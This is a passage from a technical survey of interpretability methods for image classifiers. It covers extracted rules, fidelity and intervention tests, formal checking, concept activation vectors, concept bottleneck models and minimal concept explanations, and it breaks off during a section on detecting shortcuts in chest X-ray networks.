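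If all three figures come from the same images, the rules and the network disagree on 8.9% of them. With only two classes, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. Let a be the share of images on which only the network is right, and b the share on which only the rules are right. Then

a + b = 8.9 and a − b = 93.0 − 87.3 = 5.7

so a = 7.3 and b = 1.6. The other two outcomes follow by subtraction:

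| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Network wrong | 1.6% | 5.4% |

The network misclassifies 7.0% of the images, and the rules repeat its mistake on 5.4% of the images, or about 77% of its errors. They agree with the network on 92% of the images it classifies correctly. The 77% figure is the relevant one for using the rules to explain the network's mistakes.

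The accuracies in the table also give a better baseline for agreement than 50%. Two classifiers with accuracies of 93.0% and 87.3% would agree on about 82% of images if their mistakes were unrelated (0.93 × 0.873 + 0.07 × 0.127). The rules exceed this by 9 points, so they reproduce some of the network's particular behaviour.

The validation set had 200 images, and 91.1% of 200 is not a whole number, so the figures are probably averages over several training runs. The calculation also works for averages if all three cover the same runs. But 1.6% of 200 is only about three images, so the smaller entries in the table are uncertain.

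For X-rays of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the network's accuracy was 95.4%, the rules' accuracy was 93.6% and the fidelity was 97.9%. The same calculation gives a ≈ 1.95 and b ≈ 0.15, so the rules were wrong in nearly every disagreement. With three or more classes, the rules and the network can both be wrong and still disagree, so the three published figures no longer determine the table.

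### Four tests of agreement

Papers use the word "fidelity" for tests that differ in what the rules receive as input:

| Test | Input to the rules | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | The network's own truth values for the layer before | The rules for this layer are wrong |
| Whole program | Truth values at the starting layer only | Errors arise somewhere in the chain |
| Altered images | The same, for images unlike those used to find the rules | The agreement depended on the original kind of image |
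| Intervention | Activations that a researcher has changed inside the network | The rules and the network depend on different filters |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested one layer at a time, but Townsend and colleagues had to test ERIC's program as a whole because it replaces all the remaining layers.

Both tests usually use images from the same source as the training images, which can hide a large difference between the rules and the network. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. If the pointer is below 5, it selects the left digit, and otherwise it selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network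 could use the colours and ignore the shapes.

Convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit so that colour and shape no longer matched, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edited images because they had learned to use colour. A rule set that described the task by shape would have had a fidelity of 100% on ordinary test images and 74% on the edited ones. Adding more ordinary images could not have exposed the problem. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced the error on edited images to 3%.

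Tests on altered images should compare the rules' outputs with the network's, not only with the correct labels. For example, Odense and d'Avila Garcez's rules correctly classified adversarial digits that the network got wrong, so the rules were unfaithful to the network on those images.

### Why agreement does not establish a cause

Suppose a network recognises kitchens only by filter A, which detects stoves. Filter B detects refrigerators, and in the available photographs every kitchen has both appliances and no bedroom has either. The rule "kitchen if B" then has perfect fidelity, although filter B has no effect on the network's output. If a researcher sets filter B to zero for a photograph of a kitchen, the rule's output changes to "bedroom" while the network's output remains "kitchen".

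Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a rule set with perfect fidelity can mislead readers in this way, because correlated features can replace one another. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated a rule-based explanation that replaced both with features such as previous jail time. In their study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules.

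Editing images can separate features that normally occur together, such as a stove and a refrigerator, but it can't show which internal units carry the information, because one edit may change many filters at once. For example, Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks, each with a unit that appeared to represent the pointer digit. A separate part of each network read the pointer and bypassed this unit. All the candidate explanations assumed that the unit mattered, yet they correctly predicted how the network would respond to edited images. When the researchers set the unit directly, however, the network's answer did not change.

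An intervention test for extracted rules could work as follows:

1. Run an image through the network up to the layer that the rules describe.
2. Change one filter's feature map, for example by setting every activation to zero.
3. Let the network compute its answer from the changed activations.
4. Binarise the same changed activations and apply the rules.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat for many images and filters.

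Setting a filter's feature map to zero makes a positive literal such as "filter 54 is active" false. An interchange intervention can make it true by copying in the filter's feature map from an image that activates it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines fidelity by this kind of test, requiring an explanation to match the network under corresponding changes to their internal variables as well as on ordinary inputs. The result depends on which changes the researcher tries, so a rule that passes under mild changes may fail under severe ones.

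### Silencing the filters in a rule

Few researchers have tried interventions on rules extracted from convolutional networks. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, did so for CoReX, a system whose rules describe how the image areas that matter to different filters are arranged, such as "teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle". They first silenced the filters that influenced the network's answers too little to be candidates for the rules. Then they also silenced the filters that appeared in the rules, and compared the network's performance in the two cases.

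The table shows some of the results. F1 measures performance on a scale from 0 to 1, combining the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that are detected.

| Task | Fidelity of the rules | Filters in the rules | F1 before silencing them | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or scrambled faces, training images | 0.986 | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal or scrambled faces, test images | 0.998 | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
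| Female or male faces, test images | 0.998 | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapot or vase, training images | 0.997 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, test images | 0.998 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

All five rule sets have nearly the same fidelity, but silencing their filters ruins the network's performance on one task and changes nothing on two others. Finzel and colleagues say the results strongly support the rules overall, though not perfectly. The support is weak for teapots, because the network still classified every image correctly after the ten filters in the teapot rules were silenced, when the rules could presumably no longer recognise a teapot.

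The high fidelity scores are also less impressive than they look. Finzel and colleagues appear to have learned a separate rule set for each row from the same images they used to measure fidelity. When the learning algorithm cannot cover an example with a general rule, it adds that example to the rule set as a special case, which pushes the score towards 1.

F1 can stay unchanged even if the network uses the silenced filters, because other filters may take over their role. Ngan and colleagues found that networks for chest X-rays kept their accuracy when a random 60–70% of the filters were silenced. They also grouped filters by the part of the chest they responded to. For pleural effusion, accuracy fell to chance only when they silenced certain groups together, such as those for the centre of the chest and for the area where the heart meets the diaphragm. Many filters in these groups did not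 appear in the rules, so the experiment tests the importance of the regions more than it tests the rules.

A drop in performance also needs a comparison, because silencing any 44 filters might do some damage. Finzel and colleagues report no control with random filters, but *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does. In a convolutional network for small colour photographs, amplifying eight filters chosen for their link to a class changed the network's prediction in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters under the same conditions.

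The most thorough test of rules for individual neurons was done on a transformer rather than a convolutional network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with their trees throughout whole layers, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

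Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules identified the right neurons for a particular pattern. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of pieces or because of a row. For each of the 60 playable squares, they silenced the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then measured the move's probability when it was legal through that pattern and when it was legal through another. The probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases for the matching pattern and 9.4% for the other. The effect was specific but incomplete, and they conclude that the network has other ways to find legal moves that their rules don't capture.

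Rules can also predict the effect of an intervention directly. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), each rule predicts when silencing a particular neuron will change a language model's behaviour. Rules for filters could take the same form, such as "silencing filter 54 changes the answer if filter 12 is inactive".

The way a filter is silenced can affect the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared two ways to replace the activations of components left out of an explanation, and activations taken from other inputs gave lower scores than average activations. If a filter is normally active on every image, setting its feature map to zero gives the later layers an input they have never received, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. Trying several replacement values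 would show how much the score depends on the choice.

### Checking a rule for every input

All of these tests check only a sample of inputs. If a rule is wrong on a share ρ of inputs, finding a mistake with probability 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ρ random tests. A researcher needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing a rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs. A formal check instead tries to prove that the rule holds for every input.

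Wurm writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule holds if no input satisfies φ and violates ψ. A refutation is easy to verify given which conditions hold and which ReLU neurons have a positive input. The network is then a linear function, and a computer can quickly determine whether any input matches that description.

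Confirming a rule is harder because the check may have to rule out a counterexample for every pattern of active and inactive neurons, and a network with 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Wurm's proof that checking is co-NP-complete covers simple thresholds, M-of-N rules and conditions on weighted sums. It also covers networks whose neurons take only the values 0 and 1, so using a binary network doesn't make the general problem easy.

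ReLU activations are never negative, so ERIC's L1 norm is a plain sum, and a threshold on it is a linear condition that fits Wurm's framework. NeSyFOLD's L2 norm contains squares, so Wurm's proof doesn't cover its literals directly.

Wurm also asks whether a whole set of rules is consistent (some network could obey all of them) and exhaustive (it allows at most one output for each input). Both properties are co-NP-hard to check for the usual kinds of rules. He then proves that a finite set of threshold, weighted-sum and M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output for every input.

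This is because any other ReLU network has a region where its output changes gradually. Within a small enough part of this region, each rule's condition is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Shifting the outputs slightly inside that part, using only values the network already produces there, gives a different network that obeys the same rules. The limit applies to exact numerical outputs, so rules that only have to determine a class can still do so completely.

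Formal checking has limited use for most of the rule sets described so far, because any rule with a fidelity below 100% already has a counterexample. It is better suited to narrower claims, such as "this rule holds for all small changes to this photograph", which a researcher can express by adding bounds to φ. Without bounds, the check also covers random pixel patterns that no camera would produce, and a rule that fails only on those may still describe well how the network classifies photographs.

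### Networks that can be read exactly

Another way to avoid the gap between rules and network is to build a network that is itself a set of formulas. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* uses a logic in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are

¬x = 1 − x

x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a form of "and"

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a form of "or"

A neuron can compute these operations exactly. If its activation function limits the output to the range from 0 to 1 and its two inputs each have weight 1, it computes x ⊗ y with bias −1 and x ⊕ y with bias 0. A weight of −1 and a suitable bias negate an input. If every neuron has this form, one can read the network's formula from the inputs to the output without a search or any loss of fidelity.

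The difficulty is that training normally produces fractional weights such as 0.73. The paper compares three ways to push the weights to −1, 0 or 1. Two succeeded in all ten runs on each of six small tabular data sets, but the resulting neurons often combined their inputs in ways that didn't match any single operation, so the formulas again had to be approximated. The third can produce exact formulas, but the number of its ten runs that produced whole-number weights ranged from none to all, depending on the data set.

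The paper reports only one formula that needed no approximation at all. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about describing robots, and reads

¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour)

Each name stands for a true-or-false feature of the robot. The formula classified 97.2% of test cases correctly, but the method averaged 71.4% over its ten runs. None of the data sets contained images, and the largest had 111 input features, compared with the 150,528 numbers in a colour image for VGG16.

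Exact formulas are also possible for convolutional filters. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) describes a network whose filters are small blocks designed so that a computer can list their output for every possible input. This list is a truth table, which converts directly into a Boolean formula. A block with nine binary inputs would have a 512-row table.

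*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) presents a method that learns a Boolean rule from examples and then converts it into a ReLU network, rather than extracting a rule from an existing network. The resulting network gives the same answer as the rule for every true-or-false input. Further training can break this match, so the guarantee applies only to the network as first built.

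An exact formula passes all four tests of agreement, including interventions, as long as nobody simplifies it. A shorter formula with the same outputs may leave out some of the neurons, so that it no longer shows what happens when one of those neurons changes. Methods that produce exact formulas also can't explain an existing network, because the network must have the required form from the start. An approximate rule set can describe almost any network, but its fidelity has to be measured. Low fidelity may not matter when the rule set is meant to replace the last layers instead of explaining them, as with the rules that had 24% fidelity and 79% accuracy.

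### Measuring readability

A rule set can match the network perfectly and still be unreadable. Researchers usually judge readability by the size of the rule set, and Sawant and Krejčí write that people's understanding falls dramatically as the number of conditions grows. The measured size of an M-of-N rule depends on whether one counts the literals it lists or the conditions in its much longer written-out form.

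Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules harder for people to use. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants did three tasks:

- predict the system's recommendation from the rules and a description of an alien;
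- check whether a given recommendation followed from the rules;
- decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct.

The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of their conclusions, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition appeared in different rules. They recorded response times, accuracy and how easy participants found the rules to use. New concepts consistently affected performance more than repeated conditions did, across the tasks and both subjects.

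This matters because several methods shorten rule sets by introducing new concepts. Readers have to look up and remember NeSyFOLD's exception symbols, the groups of filters in NeSyFOLD-G and the intermediate filters in a layered program. A count of conditions gives each of these symbols the same weight as a literal about a single filter, so two rule sets of equal size may differ greatly in how hard they are to use. But the aliens' rules were short and used ordinary words, so the study can't show how people cope with hundreds of conditions about filters whose names may be inaccurate.

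A rule list's size also excludes the unwritten conditions created by the order of its rules. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately with unordered rules than with an ordered list. The number of conditions someone must check to explain one image may therefore be a better measure for local explanations than the size of the whole rule set.

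Some researchers measure interpretability by more than size. Lakkaraju and Bastani used seven measures of interpretability to construct their explanations, including the length of the longest rule and the number of cases in which several rules overlap. Finzel and colleagues asked four people experienced in identifying birds to rank different explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. The participants preferred rules combined with highlighted images to either one alone. Their rankings agreed moderately well for sparrows but hardly at all for blackbirds. The study did not test whether they could predict what the network would do.

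## Extracted rules and concept-based explanation

Rule extraction starts from the network's own units and looks for names for them afterwards, while concept-based explanation starts from a property such as "striped" or "bone spur" and measures how far the network's output depends on it. The property may come from a person, a text description or an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in the activations. Network Dissection combines elements of both approaches by matching single filters with annotated concepts.

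An extracted rule set makes predictions, so researchers can count how often they match the network's. Most concept methods instead produce a score, a heat map or a list of concepts. Researchers can check these against labelled images to see whether the concept is present, or change the activations to see whether the network uses it. A concept method starts with a named concept, and the doubt is whether that concept is linked to the output, whereas an extracted rule already links its terms to the output, and the doubt is whether those terms are named correctly.

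### Concept activation vectors

The best-known concept method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. To measure how stripes affect the class "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and run both through the network up to the chosen layer.
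2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra image, compute S = ∇h · v, where h is the network's score for "zebra" before the softmax and ∇h is the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's activations.
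5. Report the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly towards "striped". In a layer with two neurons, a "striped" vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. This score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets a score of 1.

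Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. The word matched the picture more often for some networks than for others. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each had relied on the words. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, for two of the networks could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time,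 when guessing would give 50%.

Later work has found the vectors less stable than this result suggests. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that a vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that the vector also changes with the layer and with the concept's position in the image. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), scores can also include the effects of correlated concepts. If most striped animals in the examples stand on grass, part of the score for "striped" may be due to the grass.

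Researchers still use the vectors and try to make them more reliable. *GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from several layers into one. *ConEx* (2026) replaces the linear classifier with the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept.

### Discovered concepts

Someone who chooses the concepts may leave out the one that matters. Discovery methods avoid this by searching the activations for recurring patterns, which then need names, just as filters do. One of them, ICE, dates from 2021. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*:

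1. Run images of one class through the network and record the last feature maps. With d filters, each position in each image gives a list of d numbers, none of them negative.
2. Stack these lists as the rows of a matrix Z, and choose the number of concepts, k.
3. Find two matrices without negative entries, H and U, such that HᵀU is as close as possible to Z. Each of the k rows of U is a concept direction, and H contains the amount of each concept at each position. This is non-negative matrix factorisation.
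4. For a new image, keep U fixed and fit new amounts. They form one map per concept, which shows where the concept occurs.
5. Multiply a concept's average amount by the class's weight for its direction to get the concept's contribution to the class score.

Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 2) in a layer with two filters. Activations of (3, 6) at some position then contain 3 units of the concept. If the filters' weights for a class are 0.5 and 1, the concept's weight is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, and an average amount of 0.4 contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to the class score.

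Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-Hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, find concepts by clustering the activations from each class's training images. They match every position in a new image to the nearest cluster and predict the class whose clusters occur most often. On photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet-34 network was 79.1% accurate. Classifying by clusters was 75.2% accurate with only the network's last block of layers and 52.8% accurate with the last three blocks. The extra blocks gave more detailed concept maps but made the classes harder to tell apart.

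### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part of the network, g, predicts concepts from the image x, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Almost any network can take this form if the designer gives one layer exactly one neuron per concept and adds a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Only the training images need concept labels.

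Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

| Training | What the second part learns from | Bird error | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | The predictions of a finished first part | 24.3% | 0.418 |
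| Joint | The first part's predictions, while both parts train together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The X-ray error is the root mean squared error on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Using the concepts does not increase the error on X-rays, but it increases the error on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points.

A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that value and let the second part of the model compute a new grade. In simulations, correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after closely enough.

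The experiments are also relevant to methods that analyse ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from the layers of the standard network. These classifiers were wrong on 9.3% of attributes, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. A linear classifier can use every neuron in a layer, so single filters would probably match the attributes even less well. The concepts a network learns may not be the ones experts use.

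One weakness of the bird results is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a model could recognise the species first and then infer its attributes. Another concern is leakage, in which a predicted value carries information about the class beyond the concept itself. For example, a value of 0.7 for "black wings" might indicate one species and 0.8 another. A binarised literal can leak less because it has only two values.

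Researchers are still working on these problems in 2026. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) is about the same bird photographs, *CBM-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines their practical value.

### Minimal sets of concepts

TCAV scores one concept at a time and cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead:

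- An **abductive explanation** is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever of the other concepts one erases.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all the others stay.

Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

Suppose a photograph contains a boat, the sea and a harbour. The boat adds 4 to a total, the sea and the harbour add 2 each, and the network predicts "ship" when the total exceeds 3.

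| Concepts kept | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | other |
| Boat | 4 | ship |
| Sea | 2 | other |
| Harbour | 2 | other |
| Boat, sea | 6 | ship |
| Boat, harbour | 6 | ship |
| Sea, harbour | 4 | ship |
| All three | 8 | ship |

The search begins with the empty set, which is not enough to guarantee the prediction. Among the single concepts, only the boat is enough, so {boat} is an abductive explanation and the search can skip every larger set that contains the boat. The only pair left is {sea, harbour}, which is also enough. The contrastive explanations are {boat, sea} and {boat, harbour}. Erasing any one concept doesn't change the prediction, so someone who erased concepts only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

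For this photograph, the two abductive explanations amount to the rule

ship ← boat ∨ (sea ∧ harbour)

Canizales and colleagues get their concept vectors from CLIP, the model that represents images and words in the same way. They average CLIP's representations of several captions that mention a concept, so they need no labelled images. Linear maps translate the activations of the network under study into CLIP's space and back. The simplest way to erase a concept is to remove the part of the activations that points along its vector. For activations z and a concept vector c of length 1, this gives

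r = z − (z · c)c

When many vectors overlap, a more general formula removes the chosen concepts without changing the strength of the others. Canizales and colleagues compared this method with two existing ones.

The definition of an abductive explanation requires a test for every combination of the other concepts. To avoid this, Canizales and colleagues assume that the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. A single test with all the other concepts erased is then enough. Without monotonicity, that test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the photograph also contained a runway that lowered the total by 2. The boat would pass the single test with a total of 4, but the boat and the runway together would reach only 2. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that supports the assumption, but do not prove it for their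 networks.

There are still too many sets to test them all. With 300 concepts, 45,150 sets contain just one or two concepts. A faster algorithm uses the fact that every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one, as in the example. It picks a small set that overlaps with all the contrastive explanations found so far. If keeping only this set preserves the prediction, the algorithm shrinks it to an abductive explanation. Otherwise, erasing all the other concepts changes the prediction, so the algorithm shrinks that group to a new contrastive explanation. Another algorithm tests explanations found for one image on other images that the network treats the same way.

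Canizales and colleagues tested five models, including ResNet-18 and VGG19 networks, on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. They explained groups of images, such as all the trucks that a network failed to recognise. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in most groups. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones did.

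The coverage figures leave out images whose predictions changed even when the method kept all the concepts, for example because the translation to CLIP and back was imprecise. Some common explanations are also hard to believe, such as "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ship photographs. The network may depend on strange features, or the vectors or the translation may be wrong. For correctly classified deer, "forest" alone was enough in some cases, but the simple erasure method also keeps everything in the activations that the vocabulary has no word for.

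### Prime implicants at a hidden layer

In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for sets of hidden units that are sufficient for a prediction. They call each unit in a hidden layer a concept, whether or not a person could name it. A prime implicant is a minimal set of units whose current values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other units take. Early rule-extraction methods searched for similar sets of incoming links.

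The guarantee is easy to check if a linear layer follows and every unit's value lies between 0 and 1. Let S be the units held fixed. For each rival class k, let Δ_q be unit q's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for k, and let δ be the same difference between the biases. The smallest possible lead over k is

Γ_k(S) = δ + Σ_{q in S} x_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q)

The last sum sets every free unit to its most harmful value, which is 1 if the unit favours the rival and 0 otherwise. S is sufficient if Γ_k(S) is positive for every rival. The search starts with all the units and removes one at a time, as long as every Γ_k stays positive.

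In the ship example, δ is −3 and the boat's Δ is 4, so fixing the boat gives a lead of 1. Suppose there is also a runway unit with Δ = −2 and a value of 0 for this photograph. If the runway unit is free, the smallest lead is −3 + 4 − 2 = −1, so fixing the boat is no longer enough. Fixing the runway unit at 0 as well restores the lead of 1. A prime implicant can therefore include the absence of a concept, much like the rule "ship if boat and not runway".

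The order in which units are removed affects how many remain. Without the runway unit, removing the boat first leaves {sea, harbour}, which is minimal but larger than {boat}. Hoarau and colleagues compared three orders on a network that recognised cats, dogs and birds from 512 filter averages. The most carefully chosen order left an average of 354 units and took 331 milliseconds. A faster order left 372 in 6 milliseconds, and an arbitrary order left 434.

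Even the smallest sets contained about 69% of the units, so Hoarau and colleagues show them as heat maps. The sets are large because the guarantee covers every combination of values, including many that no photograph could produce. The five-literal rule for person 32 in the Olivetti faces is far shorter, but it is not guaranteed to hold for activations from images outside that collection.

The method also requires changes to many networks. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so a free unit that raises another class's score could outweigh any lead the predicted class has. Hoarau and colleagues used a sigmoid to keep the values between 0 and 1, and replaced the network's two dense layers with a newly trained linear one. Their guarantees apply to this modified network.

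### Completeness guarantees

Whether a set of discovered concepts captures enough of what the network uses is a separate question. Kůr and colleagues answer it by splitting the network into a first part h, which produces the activations, and a second part g, which turns them into the output. An encoder converts the activations into amounts of each concept, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these amounts. This setup has three errors, each a root mean square over the images:

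- The **reconstruction error** (RE) compares the rebuilt activations with the originals.
- The **fidelity error** (FE) compares the network's output from the rebuilt activations with its original output.
- The **model completeness error** (MCE) is the lowest error any function could achieve when predicting the output from the concepts.

They satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

where L limits how much g can magnify a change in its input. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by g is one of the functions that the completeness error considers. The second follows from the definition of L. If L is 4 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the fidelity error is at most 2. For a single class score from a linear final layer, L can be the length of the class's weight vector.

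The completeness error resembles the limit that binarisation puts on rule fidelity. But Kůr and colleagues measure differences between numerical outputs instead of counting matching answers, and a small error can still change the class if two scores are close.

They tested the bounds on ResNet-50 with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth after the last block of convolutional layers. Replacing the decoder and g with other functions trained on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the concepts held little information that the original g did not already use.

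When the decoder and g are both linear, the concepts' contributions plus a constant exactly equal the output from the rebuilt activations. Kůr and colleagues also prove an error bound for nonlinear decoders, but in their tests the bound was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the actual error.

None of these guarantees covers what the concepts mean. An encoder that copied every activation unchanged would have no error but explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

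### Expert rules over named concepts

Rules can also come from experts rather than the network. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which chooses among rules written in advance. One rule identifies a green metallic sweat bee by its green head and thorax and the pollen on its hind legs, provided it has neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs. Separate classifiers detect these concepts in a photograph. FLUENT combines their outputs with the network's predicted class, accounts for the measured error rates of the classifiers and the network, and selects the best-supported rule.

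These rules justify a label in an expert's terms, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The meaning of these terms is clear from the start, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that a selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. On a set of artificial images, a classifier based on ResNet-50 was 39.0% accurate, while the classes implied by the selected rules were 85.3% accurate, so the two can have agreed on at most 54% of the images. On photographs of bees, the rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks tested, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points.

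### Choosing between rules and concepts

| Approach | Scope | Combinations and absences | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | A layer or the whole network, and single images | "And", "or", "not" and M-of-N | Usually single filters |
| TCAV | One class | One concept at a time | Directions |
| ICE | One class, with maps for single images | A sum of contributions | Directions |
| Concept bottleneck | The whole model | Depends on the second part | One trained neuron per concept |
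| Minimal concept sets | One image, or a summary for a group | Combinations, with each concept marked as present or absent | Directions |
| Prime implicants | One image | Combinations of exact values, high or low | Single units |

The minimal sets for an image look like rules but are harder to apply to other images. {Boat} is sufficient for one photograph, but it may not be for another in which the boat's representation is weaker. An extracted rule includes a threshold, so it makes a prediction for every image, although the prediction may be wrong.

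Directions are more flexible than filters because a single filter is a direction along one axis. A direction can represent a concept spread over many filters, which a rule about single filters can only approximate with a long list. There are infinitely many directions, however, so someone must choose among them using examples, text or factorisation. Mixing filters made AlexNet's units harder to name, although an autoencoder's final layer became easier to describe with rules when its units were mixed. Rules can also use directions, with literals such as "the activations point towards 'striped' by more than *a*". The sparse concept layer for vision transformers already learns mixtures to use as literals.

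The best argument for extracted rules is that they give a definite answer for every image. They also show how conditions combine and which exceptions apply, and a researcher can measure their errors without concept labels. They suit someone who wants a compact description of a network's last layers and doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Concept methods have the advantage when the user already knows which concept to test. Kim and colleagues needed only example images for the concept "female" to test whether a network associates aprons with women, and TCAV showed that the concept was highly relevant to the apron class. A rule set might spread the same association over several filters with uninformative names. Contrastive sets are more useful than an average score for a single disputed prediction because they show which concepts would have to be removed to change it. A hospital building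 a new system with an agreed list of clinical signs would do better with a concept bottleneck, since its doctors can correct each predicted sign individually.

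## Using extracted rules to find and correct faults

A network can classify its test images correctly by relying on an irrelevant cue, which researchers call a shortcut. For example, if most training photographs of wolves contain snow, the network may recognise wolves by the snow, and its accuracy will stay high as long as the test photographs also contain snow. Some researchers have used extracted rules to look for shortcuts, then either edited the rules or retrained the network.

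### Greyness in COVID-19 X-rays

Ngan and colleagues, whose face classifier was discussed under fidelity, worked mainly on chest X-rays. They trained VGG16 networks to detect pleural effusion and COVID-19. For pleural effusion, they used 400 training and 80 validation images from a single collection, CheXpert, half of them from healthy people. For COVID-19, they combined 200 training images of patients from another collection with images of healthy people from CheXpert, and set aside 40 more COVID-19 images for validation. The network could therefore separate the sick from the healthy using any difference between the two collections, instead of signs of disease. The researchers knew of this risk and expected the rules to expose it.

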